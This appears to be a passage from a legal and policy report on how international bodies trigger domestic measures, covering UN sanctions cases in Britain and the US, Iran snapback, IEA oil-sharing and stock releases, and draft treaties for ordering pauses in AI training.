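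In 1999 a House of Commons committee asked for a vote on each order. The government refused because Britain would break its international obligations if Parliament rejected one.

Section 5 of the UN Participation Act serves a similar purpose in the United States. Presidents have used this section, though never section 6 on troops. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, publishes the text as *United Nations Participation Act*. When the Council calls on the United States to apply measures under Article 41, the President "may" apply them to the extent necessary, "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". Section 5 therefore allows the President to act but does not require it under domestic law, even though the Charter obliges the country to comply.

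Both statutes authorize action in advance and let an outside body trigger it. The Security Council decides when there is a threat to peace and what members must do, and the national executive turns that decision into rules for private people. Neither legislature limited how many people the measures could affect or how long they could last.

### Five men and two UN resolutions

The British power came before the courts after the Council began to order sanctions against individuals. In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered two orders that ministers had made under the 1946 Act.

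The Terrorism Order of 2006 gave effect to Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required every state to freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts or help others to commit them, but left each state to identify them. The order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect. In August 2007 it froze the assets of three brothers from East London, all British citizens. The police had never arrested or charged them with a terrorist offence, and the Treasury wrote in its first letters that the evidence was too sensitive to describe.

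The Al-Qaida Order of the same year applied automatically to anyone on a list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban, kept by a committee of all the Security Council's members. Mohammed al-Ghabra, whose assets the Treasury had already frozen under the Terrorism Order, learned from a letter that the committee had listed him and that the measures bound every UN member. He found out only later that Britain had asked for the listing.

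Hani Youssef, an Egyptian who had lived in London since 1994, was on the sanctions list at the request of a state that refused to let Britain name it. By 2009 the British foreign secretary thought Youssef should no longer be listed and had asked the committee to remove him. The committee worked by consensus, and several other governments were not ready to agree, so Britain kept his assets frozen.

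The freezes had no time limit. Anyone who gave a listed man money or other economic resources without a Treasury licence could be committing a crime. Youssef's family lived on his wife's welfare benefits, and until shortly before the hearing she had to report every item of household spending to the Treasury, including what her children bought. The judges agreed with a lower court that people under such orders were effectively "prisoners of the state".

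### Why general words were not enough

The seven judges unanimously struck down the Terrorism Order. They also struck down, by six votes to one, the part of the Al-Qaida Order that applied the UN list (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2010).

The judges relied on the principle of legality. Parliament can override basic rights, but courts assume it did not intend to do so through general or ambiguous words, because members may not have noticed what those words would permit. In the 1946 debates, speakers discussed economic and diplomatic sanctions against states, but nobody asked whether ministers should be able to cut off a resident's access to money indefinitely.

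Britain clearly had a duty to obey the Council. Article 103 of the Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties, and the judges followed an earlier ruling that these other treaties included the European Convention on Human Rights. The men therefore could not win by relying on the Convention, even though Parliament had made its rights part of British law, but they won because the government had used the wrong domestic instrument. Unlike the American non-delegation doctrine, the principle of legality leaves the legislature free to grant the power, as long as it does so openly.

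The Terrorism Order went further than the Council had required. Resolution 1373 covered people who commit or support terrorist acts, but the order covered people whom the Treasury reasonably suspected of doing so. The government argued that a test of suspicion was at least "expedient", since evidence often comes from foreign intelligence services and is incomplete. Lord Rodger accepted this, pointing out that a terrorist's banker may live in a country that will never prosecute him, so a state that waited for a conviction would leave the money available. But because the test would inevitably catch some innocent people, he thought that Parliament had to decide whether the benefit justified the harm.

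Lord Phillips, the court's president, found another limit in the word "measures" in the 1946 Act. Resolution 1373 also required states to prevent terrorists from using their territory. The Treasury's lawyer conceded that, on his argument, ministers could have used this requirement to introduce detention without trial for foreign suspects, a power the government had instead sought from Parliament. Lord Phillips answered that preventing terrorism is an objective, and that the Act covers only specific measures that the Council has decided on.

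The Al-Qaida Order is the harder case because it did exactly what the Council had asked. The majority objected that it left listed people without an effective remedy. Youssef could ask a British court to check whether his name was on the list, but no court could examine whether it belonged there. Partly for this reason, the European Union's Court of Justice had in 2008 annulled an EU regulation based on the same list, as far as it concerned Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The British judges noted that Britain, unlike the European Union, was a member of the United Nations, and based their decision on the 1946 Act.

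Lord Brown dissented on this order. He proposed that the more an order interferes with basic rights, the more clearly the Council must have required it. In his view, the Terrorism Order failed that test, but this order passed because the Council had named the people on the al-Qaida list and specified what states must do to them. He saw little point in sending the matter back to Parliament when Britain had no lawful alternative under the Charter. Lord Rodger replied that an elected parliament should still make the final decision to bring such a system into national law.

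Lord Brown's test is more practical for a government that must act quickly, since it can compare its order with the Council's text. But the test gives too little weight to the government's part in making that text. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, observed that the British executive has a seat on the body that makes the resolutions. If an order is valid whenever it copies a UN decision, ministers can help make the decision and then cite it as the source of their domestic power, which is close to what happened with Al-Ghabra's listing.

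The judges did not rule out quick action. Lord Rodger thought that ministers could lawfully make even a far-reaching order under the 1946 Act if it lasted only a short time and Parliament replaced it as soon as practicable. Lord Mance would have allowed a temporary freeze on suspects while the government gathered proof. Australia and New Zealand had similarly put Resolution 1373 into effect first by regulation and then, in 2002, by statute, whereas Britain had relied on orders for more than eight years.

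### Two weeks in 2010

The UK Supreme Court announced its decision on 27 January 2010. The Treasury asked the court to delay the decision's formal effect, by eight weeks for the Terrorism Order and six for the Al-Qaida Order, so that banks would not release the money before new legislation was ready. On 4 February the court refused, again by six votes to one.

Lord Phillips explained that the orders had been void from the day ministers made them, and a delay could not change that. A delay could work only if bankers wrongly believed they still had to obey the orders. He wrote that a court should not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". A week earlier, he had agreed to a one-month delay for part of the ruling, but he had since changed his mind.

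Lord Hope, who had proposed that delay, dissented. Everyone accepted that the court had the power to grant it, and he thought it would have practical value because the banks would keep the accounts frozen. If they released the money, the damage might be irreversible. The European judges had left the regulation in place for three months in *Kadi* to avoid such damage. The majority was more honest about the law, but Lord Hope's position is easier to reconcile with Britain's continuing duty to the United Nations, which it would break as soon as the banks paid out.

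Parliament closed the gap with the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010*. According to the Act's official notes (HM Treasury, 2010), the government introduced the bill on Friday 5 February, the Commons passed it on Monday, the Lords passed it on Tuesday, and it became law on Wednesday. The orders at stake covered 33 people in the United Kingdom and about £151,000.

The UK Parliament's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* required courts to treat the terrorism orders as valid until the end of that year. It also protected banks and others that had kept accounts frozen between 4 February and its passage. It did not protect the Treasury from liability for that period or make anyone a criminal retrospectively. The Act did not cover the Al-Qaida Order. For the UN list, the Treasury planned to rely on the EU regulation, which already applied in Britain,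 and to add British penalties under a different statute.

The episode weakens the argument that parliaments are too slow to implement sanctions. But it is poor evidence of careful scrutiny, because both houses approved in two days the same test of suspicion that the judges had found too drastic for ministers to adopt alone. Members had more time with the permanent replacement, which became law on 16 December, according to JUSTICE, a legal reform group that had intervened in the case. That Act required the Treasury to reasonably believe that someone was involved in terrorism before imposing a lasting freeze. On suspicion alone, the Treasury could impose only an interim freeze of up to 30 days.

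### The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018

Britain needed a new general statute when it left the European Union, because most of its sanctions rested on EU law. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers make sanctions regulations to carry out a UN obligation or for other purposes, such as national security or foreign policy. The main tools include asset freezes, travel bans and trade restrictions. Regulations can give automatic effect to a UN sanctions list.

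Parliament has now expressly accepted much of what the judges would not read into the 1946 Act. Ministers may impose sanctions on someone they have reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in a specified activity. People listed by the UN can ask the foreign secretary to use best endeavours to have their names removed, and can challenge a refusal in court. A British judge still cannot overrule the UN committee. A man in Youssef's position, whose removal from the list the government already supported, would gain little from these rights.

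Parliament's control over sanctions regulations depends on why ministers make them. Regulations made only to carry out a UN obligation take effect without a vote, although either house can annul them. Those with another purpose also take effect at once, but lapse unless both houses approve them within a fixed period. Parliament thus gave the government more freedom when an international body has already decided on sanctions, which is close to what ministers had asked for in 1999.

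### Rhodesian chrome

In the United States, Congress itself broke the link between a UN decision and domestic law. The dispute concerned Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965. The United States voted for the trade embargo that the Security Council imposed the next year and extended in 1968. The President applied the embargo under section 5 through executive orders that carried criminal penalties.

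Rhodesia was an important source of chromite, the ore of chromium, which is used in making steel. In 1970, with the embargo in force, the Soviet Union supplied 60% of American imports of metallurgical-grade chromite. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which barred the President from blocking imports of a strategic material from a non-Communist country if the United States allowed imports of it from Communist countries. The Treasury then licensed companies to buy Rhodesian ore.

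The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz* describes the lawsuit the group brought for Black members of Congress, Zimbabwean exiles and others. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit first held that some of them could sue. Rhodesia had refused entry to several, including Representative Charles Diggs, and two exiles could not go home. A lower court had thought their real quarrel was with Rhodesia. The appeals court disagreed because the plaintiffs, who complained that their own government was weakening the embargo, were among the people it was meant to help.

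The plaintiffs lost on the merits. Congress may override a treaty in domestic law, and they did not seriously contest this, but they argued that the President could obey both Congress and the Council by either banning chromite from Communist countries too or removing chromite from the list of strategic materials. The judges considered these to be decisions about defence and foreign policy that a court should not force on a President. In any case, they saw "no blinking the purpose and effect" of the amendment, since every member who voted on it knew that it would put the United States in breach of the Charter.

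The plaintiffs also argued that the Charter was more binding than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could escape the embargo only by leaving the United Nations. The judges found no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms. The Council had declared in February 1972 that legislation allowing such imports would be contrary to states' obligations. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later described American firms as "legally not complying" with the sanctions.

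British and American judges both asked whether the legislature had knowingly accepted the consequences of its legislation. The British judges stopped the executive because Parliament, in 1946, had not foreseen the asset freezes. The American judges let the executive proceed because Congress knew in 1971 that it was breaking the embargo.

Section 5 already allowed the President to act "notwithstanding" any other law, but the Byrd Amendment used the same phrase and prevailed because it was the later statute. Congress restored the ban in March 1977 with *An Act To amend the United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1977), which added a sentence to section 5 letting the President enforce the Rhodesian sanctions notwithstanding any other law. Because the new sentence was later than the Byrd Amendment, it took precedence.

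### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 the Security Council created a trigger that its permanent members could not veto. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Resolution 2231 ended the Council's earlier sanctions but provided for their return, an arrangement diplomats call "snapback".

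Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance by another participant. No court or expert body had to confirm the non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the provisions of six earlier resolutions would apply again. A permanent member normally uses its veto to prevent sanctions, but here a veto could only help to bring them back.

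France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium among other breaches. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of fifteen votes. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also received four. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

The sanctions still had to be made binding on European companies. In the European Union, member governments had to agree unanimously on a decision, which regulations then turned into directly binding law. They did this on 29 September, restoring the UN measures and the Union's own earlier sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian oil and a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. On the same day, Britain imposed sanctions on 71 people and organizations, using regulations on Iran's nuclear programme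 that ministers had made under the 2018 Act. It said legislation on further sectors, including energy, shipping and finance, would follow.

The main measures took effect in domestic law within about a day, but the governments had known the likely date for a month, and three of them had chosen it. They could also build on existing sanctions regimes. Acting that quickly would have been much harder without notice, especially in the European Union, where one government can delay the decision.

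Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its dispute procedure. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired on the 18th, the original end date. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had never left the deal.

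The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, since it made the trigger depend on a participant's notification and did not require the complaining state to have complied with the deal itself. But the objection about their own conduct has some basis, because in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. They had also taken a strict view of who could use the trigger when the United States tried it in August 2020. The United States had left the deal two years earlier but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument, as did most of the Council, and the sanctions did not return.

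No court has authority to settle the question for every UN member, so each government decides it for itself. In Britain, the dispute would probably make little difference to the 71 new names. Ministers chose them under a statute that also allows sanctions for foreign policy reasons, and those sanctions could stand even if the UN trigger had failed.

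## The oil-sharing trigger of the International Energy Agency

Sixteen oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. The winter before, Arab producers had cut output and embargoed some of these countries. The importers had no joint response because their existing organization, the OECD, needed unanimity to act. Under the IEA's founding treaty, a large enough loss of oil obliges every member to cut consumption, draw on reserves and share the remaining supply, unless most of the governments vote within days to stop these measures. A similar trigger brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, when the Security Council did not adopt a resolution to stop them.

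### From a finding to a duty

The treaty's terms, as amended in 2022, appear in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, on Latvia's legal database. Members must hold emergency reserves, at first equal to 60 days of net oil imports and later to 90. They must also keep a programme for cutting demand ready at all times. The thresholds compare the loss with average daily consumption over a recent year:

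- If the members as a group lose 7%, each must cut its consumption by 7%, and they begin to share oil.
- If the group loses 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.
- If a single member loses more than 7%, it absorbs the first 7% itself and the others supply the rest.

The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, "shall make a finding" when such a loss has occurred or can reasonably be expected. A committee of national officials then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, which consists of ministers or their delegates, must meet within the next 48 hours and has 48 more to decide. If the Board does nothing, members must carry out the measures within 15 days. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years puts the longest possible delay at 24 days.

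The Board can cancel, limit or postpone the measures, but only by a special majority. Each country has three basic votes, and most have extra votes for their oil consumption. The 2022 text lists thirty countries, and at least 23 of them, together holding 60% of all the votes, must agree to stop a group-wide activation. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, too few to block activation alone or to stop the others from blocking it. At least 27 countries must agree to stop aid to a single member.

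The founders gave the first decision to international staff because they expected governments to disagree in a crisis. If the staff make no finding, a member can ask for one and then take the matter to the Board, which can activate the measures by an ordinary majority. But the Board must be unanimous to impose any duty not already in the treaty.

### What two members would owe

Suppose the members normally consume 40 million barrels a day and a war removes 4 million. That is 10% of their consumption, so each must cut consumption by 7%. The group may then consume 37.2 million barrels a day but has only 36 million. The missing 1.2 million must come from reserves, and the treaty divides this amount among the members in proportion to the reserves each must hold.

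Countries A and B each consume 2 million barrels of oil a day, all of it imported. Each must hold 180 million barrels in reserve, one-fifteenth of the group's total, and so must supply one-fifteenth of the missing oil. The war cuts A's imports by 5% and B's by 20%.

| Thousand barrels a day | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Consumption after the 7% cut | 1,860 | 1,860 |
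| Taken from reserves | 80 | 80 |
| Share of current supply | 1,780 | 1,780 |
| Imports still arriving | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Result | gives up 120 | receives 180 |

Country A could have managed with a 5% cut in demand and no use of its reserves. Instead it has to cut demand by more than the supply it lost, draw on its reserves and let 120,000 barrels a day go to other countries. Like any member, it may use reserves above the required level in place of demand cuts, but it has no similar alternative to sharing oil.

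Oil companies would do most of the sharing by redirecting cargoes, at first voluntarily. If that did not move enough oil, governments could order them to redirect more. The companies worried about being sued for breaking contracts. In 1980 the Board set up an arbitration centre for disputes between buyers and sellers, but members refused to accept liability for the costs of their own orders.

### How members consented

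Governments signed the treaty on 18 November 1974 and applied it provisionally from that day, as far as their existing legislation allowed. They had until 1 May 1975 to confirm that their constitutional procedures were complete. Article 66 requires each member to pass any laws it needs to carry out the treaty and the Board's decisions, so a state that joined without them would already be in breach. After an initial three years, a member can leave on twelve months' notice.

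Some countries passed a statute for this purpose alone. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gave the government and the energy minister powers to meet the country's obligations, and attached the treaty as a schedule.

The United States joined the IEA by executive agreement, without a Senate vote on the treaty. Congress supplied the domestic powers in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, which also created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stock of crude oil. The President may sell oil from the reserve, without a vote in Congress, after finding that a severe energy supply interruption or the country's obligations under the IEA treaty require it. This is contingent legislation with two triggers, one domestic and one international, and the President makes the finding in both cases.

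Congress kept more control over measures affecting private companies and consumers. The President may issue a rule requiring oil companies to take part in international sharing, but must first send it to Congress with a finding that the treaty requires it. The rule expires within twelve months of being sent. The treaty also required members to have measures to restrain demand ready at all times. For petrol rationing, the 1975 Act required Congress to approve a standby plan in advance. President Carter submitted one in 1979, during an oil crisis, but the House rejected it in May. Congress accepted a revised procedure later that year.

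Companies also needed protection from antitrust law before they could exchange information about their supplies. Section 252 of the Act provides this protection on conditions that include government approval. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Secretariat asked for approval on the 9th and received it on the 17th. The American legislation was due to expire at the end of September, so Congress had to renew it during the crisis.

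German law gives the executive broader powers over the economy. The Bundestag passed the first Energy Security Act in November 1973, within weeks of the embargo, and the government used it to ban Sunday driving. The version adopted in December 1974 lets the government regulate the production, transport, storage, sale and use of fuels by ordinance. The government must find that the energy supply is in danger or disrupted and that market measures cannot solve the problem in time. The Act also covers ordinances that carry out duties under the IEA treaty. An ordinance that lasts more than six months needs the Bundesrat's consent.

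The Bundestag does not vote on these ordinances, although it does vote on armed deployments. It gave its consent by passing the Act, which under Article 80 of the Basic Law must define the content, purpose and extent of the power it grants. A separate 1978 law set up the EBV, an association that refiners and importers must join and fund, to hold most of the country's compulsory stocks. The EBV now holds stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and the economy ministry can release them by ordinance.

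Both countries thus let the executive release stored oil quickly, without a new vote. Both were also willing to let it control private supplies, but with time limits and, in the United States, closer supervision by Congress. Parliaments seem to find it easier to consent in advance to using a stockpile than to rationing.

### Sweden's request in 1979

No one had activated the sharing system by 1994, according to the IEA's history, although the Iranian revolution brought it close. Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978. By March 1979 the group's loss was well below 7%, but some members had each lost more than 7%. The Board agreed that members would reduce their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of consumption. It described this as a political commitment with no legal force. It also did not divide the total among countries, so nobody could say which government had failed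 to do its part.

In May, Sweden asked the Board to activate sharing for its own shortage, which exceeded 7%. It was the only formal request in the agency's first twenty years. The Board found too little support and sent the matter back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage partly to a severe winter and Swedish price controls. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, the special causes faded, and Sweden no longer needed the sharing.

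The episode shows how much discretion a numerical trigger can leave. In June 1980 the agency's Executive Director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to members that the system was meant for embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for normal market fluctuations, strikes or shortages that would soon end. The treaty's thresholds contain no such exceptions. That December, with oil prices near $40 a barrel after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, ministers agreed on new measures to calm the market. One stated purpose was to keep members out of situations that would justify activating oil sharing for a single country.

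The crisis had also exposed a flaw in the threshold, since prices more than doubled although the group never came close to losing 7% of its oil. In 1984 the Board therefore adopted a looser procedure for coordinated stock releases, known as CERM, which requires no minimum loss. Members consult on how much oil to release, and each decides on its contribution under national law. The drawback, according to the IEA's history, is that CERM needs a political decision before any stocks are released. *The International Energy Agency* (Paterson and Fleming, 2021) calls the size of the loss needed for activation the treaty's "crunch point" in recent decades.

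In 1995 the Board extended the new approach to large disruptions. Even after a 7% loss of supply, it would normally consider stock releases and other measures before compulsory sharing, the treaty's main mechanism. The decision did not change the treaty, but governments had agreed that they preferred not to use compulsory sharing.

### Six coordinated releases

Members have released stocks together six times. The procedure was so informal that, as Paterson and Fleming report, scholars disagree about whether the early releases counted as uses of CERM.

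| Decision | Cause | Time since the disruption began | Amount agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | Five months after the invasion of Kuwait | 2.5 million barrels a day |
| 2 September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| 23 June 2011 | Libyan civil war | About four months | 60 million barrels |
| 1 March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 5 days | About 63 million barrels |
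| 1 April 2022 | The same war | 36 days | 120 million barrels |
| 11 March 2026 | War with Iran | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

The first release came closest to a pre-authorization. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the UN embargo removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market, but other producers made up most of the loss. The Board spent the autumn of 1990 asking each government to make all the necessary decisions in advance, and by December all had done so. On 11 January 1991, four days before the UN's deadline for Iraq to withdraw, the Board adopted a plan that set a contribution for each country. The United States would supply 1,125,000 barrels a day from stocks and Japan 350,000, and Sweden would cut demand by 21,000.

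The Board let the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, activate the plan after consulting the members. Steeg telephoned them when the bombing began on 17 January and gave notice the same day. The measures had to take effect within 15 days. Governments had thus consented six days earlier to a defined action in a known crisis, much as the Bundestag did before the Kosovo bombing. The plan ended on 6 March. Buyers took only about half of the oil the United States and Germany had offered, because the war went well and supply held up. An IEA official argued that the offer mattered more than the sales because it reassured the market.

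Later releases relied on members agreeing to act after a disruption had begun. In 2005 the United States offered 30 million barrels for sale four days after the decision, but sold only 11 million. The long delay in 2011 had more to do with deciding whether to act than with domestic law, because members had tolerated the loss of Libyan oil since February. The two decisions in 2022 totaled 183 million barrels, which Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) compares with the latest release.

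### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was a far more serious test. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and according to the IEA (2026), exports through it fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level. On 11 March, a day after an emergency meeting, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, equal to twenty days of the strait's normal traffic.

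Each country could choose a timetable suited to its circumstances. The IEA (2026) announced that members in Asia and Oceania would make oil available at once, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March. President Trump authorized the release of 172 million barrels from the American reserve, to be delivered over about 120 days, according to Offshore Technology. The contributions listed by the IEA (2026) totaled 426 million barrels, including 79.8 million from Japan and 19.5 million from Germany. Canada's 23.6 million consisted entirely of extra production.

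Governments promised the oil quickly but delivered it more slowly. By 3 October they had released 325 million barrels, and diesel was scarce. G7 leaders had just promised up to 100 million barrels over four months, but did not explain whether this included the 75 million still outstanding from March (Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA*). On 15 October the Board agreed to promptly release about 100 million more barrels, "in line with national circumstances" (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026)). By then, some countries had supplied more than they had pledged. The treaty's sharing system would have given members 15 days to begin and a daily amount to meet.

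The loss very probably passed the treaty's threshold. If nine-tenths of the strait's traffic stopped, the market lost about 18 million barrels a day, roughly a sixth of world consumption. Pipelines and extra production elsewhere would reduce that figure, and the treaty counts the members' own losses, which are harder to estimate. But the IEA called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Its announcements describe stock releases that governments agreed to make, and mention no Secretariat finding, compulsory 7% cut or duty to share.

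### Deterrent or unused duty

The trigger could deter embargoes, since an embargo against one member makes less sense if the others must share their oil with it. Exporters have not repeated the 1973 embargo on the same scale, but they had other reasons for restraint. Paterson and Fleming argue that OPEC, the exporters' organization, learned that using oil as a weapon encouraged its customers to find other suppliers and fuels. After Sweden's experience, an exporter might also have doubted that the members would share.

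There is better evidence that the treaty made governments prepare. It gave them a reason to build stocks, collect data from companies and pass emergency laws, and the agency has run tests of the system since 1976, according to OECD's *Partnership of International Organisations for Effective International Rulemaking*. The importers had almost none of this in 1973. In 1991 and 2026 they could agree on a release within days partly because most of them already had the oil and the power to release it. After seven months of releases in 2026, members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks (Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026)).

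The treaty has been less successful at maintaining those preparations. The American reserve had fallen to about 285 million barrels by September 2026, against a capacity of 714 million. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports a federal watchdog's warning that the American reserve is ageing and has no target size.

Governments have repeatedly avoided compulsory oil sharing. They declined to activate it for Sweden, acted in 1980 to avoid needing it, and decided in 1995 to try other measures first. They had a strong motive to avoid it. After the 1979 crisis, the US General Accounting Office warned that the United States would have to divert imports to other members in most disruptions. It also warned that data errors and the lack of a full procedure for price disputes cast doubt on whether the system would work.

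Governments sometimes had practical reasons to avoid the sharing system, though. Spot trading grew about twentyfold in the agency's first two decades, so extra oil could reach buyers through the market without officials redirecting tankers. A stock release also helps when supply losses are far below the 7% trigger. When all 32 member governments choose a release instead of sharing, they exceed the majority needed to cancel the treaty's measures.

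A member in Sweden's position has more reason to complain. The treaty's trigger was supposed to protect a country facing a shortage that the others did not share, and CERM gives that country no right to oil. It can still ask for a finding under the treaty, but the other governments have spent four decades making arrangements so that they would not need one.

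## An order to halt training in a joint AI project

The oil importers could define their trigger as a 7% loss of supply because companies already counted barrels. Dangerous AI is harder to define with a number. Drafters of AI agreements have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, which inspectors can estimate before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

### Two draft treaties with a power to pause

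The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Sixteen H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The ban would cover most leading models, since about 30 had already used more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

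A technical body would monitor the approved training runs. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause a run, or a class of runs, until it judged it safe to continue. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions. As with the oil treaty, the pause would stand unless governments stopped it. But one government could cancel a pause in its own laboratory, while stopping an oil activation takes a large majority.

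A related draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an international agency almost the same power. Neither draft's pause clause has a time limit or gives the operator a hearing.

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could also change the computation thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The drafters had a good reason to include this power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the ban would have to drop from 10^24 to about 10^23 operations in two years, and to 10^22 in a little over four, to cover models of the same capability. The draft restricts the research behind this trend, but the threshold would probably still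 have to change, so a parliament that approved the treaty might be approving a number that would later be replaced.

The amendment clause is a more serious problem for any country outside the council. Amendments to the treaty's main text would take effect once the council agreed, so the United States and China could rewrite Germany's obligations without a German vote. The German and Estonian courts accepted the euro bailout fund largely because nobody could raise either country's maximum liability without that country's consent. They would be unlikely to accept a treaty in which two other governments could change any clause. Leaving would also be difficult, because a departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision.

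The draft is less specific about domestic law. Each party must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the thresholds, and must set up an agency that can punish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite the American statutes that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol as precedents. The pause clause does not specify whether an order would bind the company running the computers or only its government. Under several constitutions, this difference determines how much consent a parliament must give.

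### A project with four members

MIRI's draft is mainly a ban. Under a joint project, governments would instead build advanced AI together so that they don't have to race each other. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think such a project would be unsafe now, though they mention a globally monitored one as a possible condition for lifting their ban.

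Suppose the nine-country project from the beginning of this report has only four members: the United States, Germany, Estonia and Britain. Their treaty creates an international organization that has its own staff and trains one large model at a time in its own data centre in Germany. Each member has one vote on the council, which appoints a safety board of seven independent experts. If a test listed in the treaty shows that a model has crossed a stated limit, the board can order a pause in training of up to thirty days. Three votes on the council can end the pause early or extend it for another thirty days, so any member, including the United States, can be outvoted.

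The members would not want to stop their joint run while one of them continued the same work at home, so the board's orders can also cover government laboratories and private companies in the member states that are training similar models with more than 10^26 operations. In those cases the order goes to the member's government, which must carry it out within 24 hours. The board orders a pause for all three at six o'clock on a Friday evening.

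### The project's own computers

The project's director can stop the joint run within minutes, because the director controls the machines and works for an organization whose treaty requires obedience to the board. The engineers save the model's current state and can resume training from it later. Leaving the chips idle costs money but destroys nothing.

For the organization to order a halt to training, each member needs only to have joined the treaty properly and given the organization legal personality and the usual immunities. No member needs a statute on AI training. In Germany, the requirements are a law approving the treaty and an agreement on the site. The organization gives orders only to its own staff and contractors, so it exercises no public power over anyone in Germany, and the rules on transferring sovereign powers should not apply.

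Few people could sue over the pause. A contractor might claim lost fees, and a staff member might challenge a dismissal that followed it. The organization's immunity would normally keep such claims out of German courts, but the project should provide another forum. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), which concerned workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity partly because the workers had reasonable alternative ways to protect their rights. An arbitration clause and a staff tribunal would meet most of this concern without delaying the pause.

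### A member government's laboratory

If a national laboratory owned by the US Department of Energy were training a model that the order covered, the President could tell the department to stop, and the department could act the same day. Contractors operate nearly all of these laboratories, but a standard clause in federal contracts lets an official stop work for up to 90 days. The contractor could claim its extra costs through a later price adjustment but could not insist on continuing.

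Congress could still obstruct the halt. A law requiring the laboratory to finish the model by a certain date would override an earlier treaty in American courts, as the Byrd Amendment overrode the embargo on Rhodesia. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also limits the President's power to delay spending that Congress has approved. One pause for safety would probably not breach it, but a series of extensions that amounted to cancelling the programme might.

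In Germany, much depends on what counts as a government laboratory. The defence minister can give orders to a military research institute. Universities and bodies such as the Max Planck institutes receive public money, but Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects their freedom of research. The state may restrict this freedom only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health, and it needs a statute to do so. If the ministry stopped a professor's training run without a statute, the professor could go to an administrative court and would probably win. The negotiators could avoid some of this trouble by listing the laboratories that each government controls.

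A government that ignored an order to halt training in its own laboratory would face little legal risk at home. After *Medellín* and the methyl bromide case, an American judge would be unlikely to enforce a treaty body's decision against the President unless Congress had made it law. A secret military training run might not be detected. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors rely more on automated monitoring and less on physical access at sensitive sites. This makes it easier for armed forces to accept inspection but harder for the other members to trust the result.

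### A private company in the United States

An American company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre in Texas. The treaty obliges the United States to stop the training, but the order is addressed to the government and gives no one power over the company. The President cannot compel the company to stop without authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman had needed such authority to seize the steel mills.

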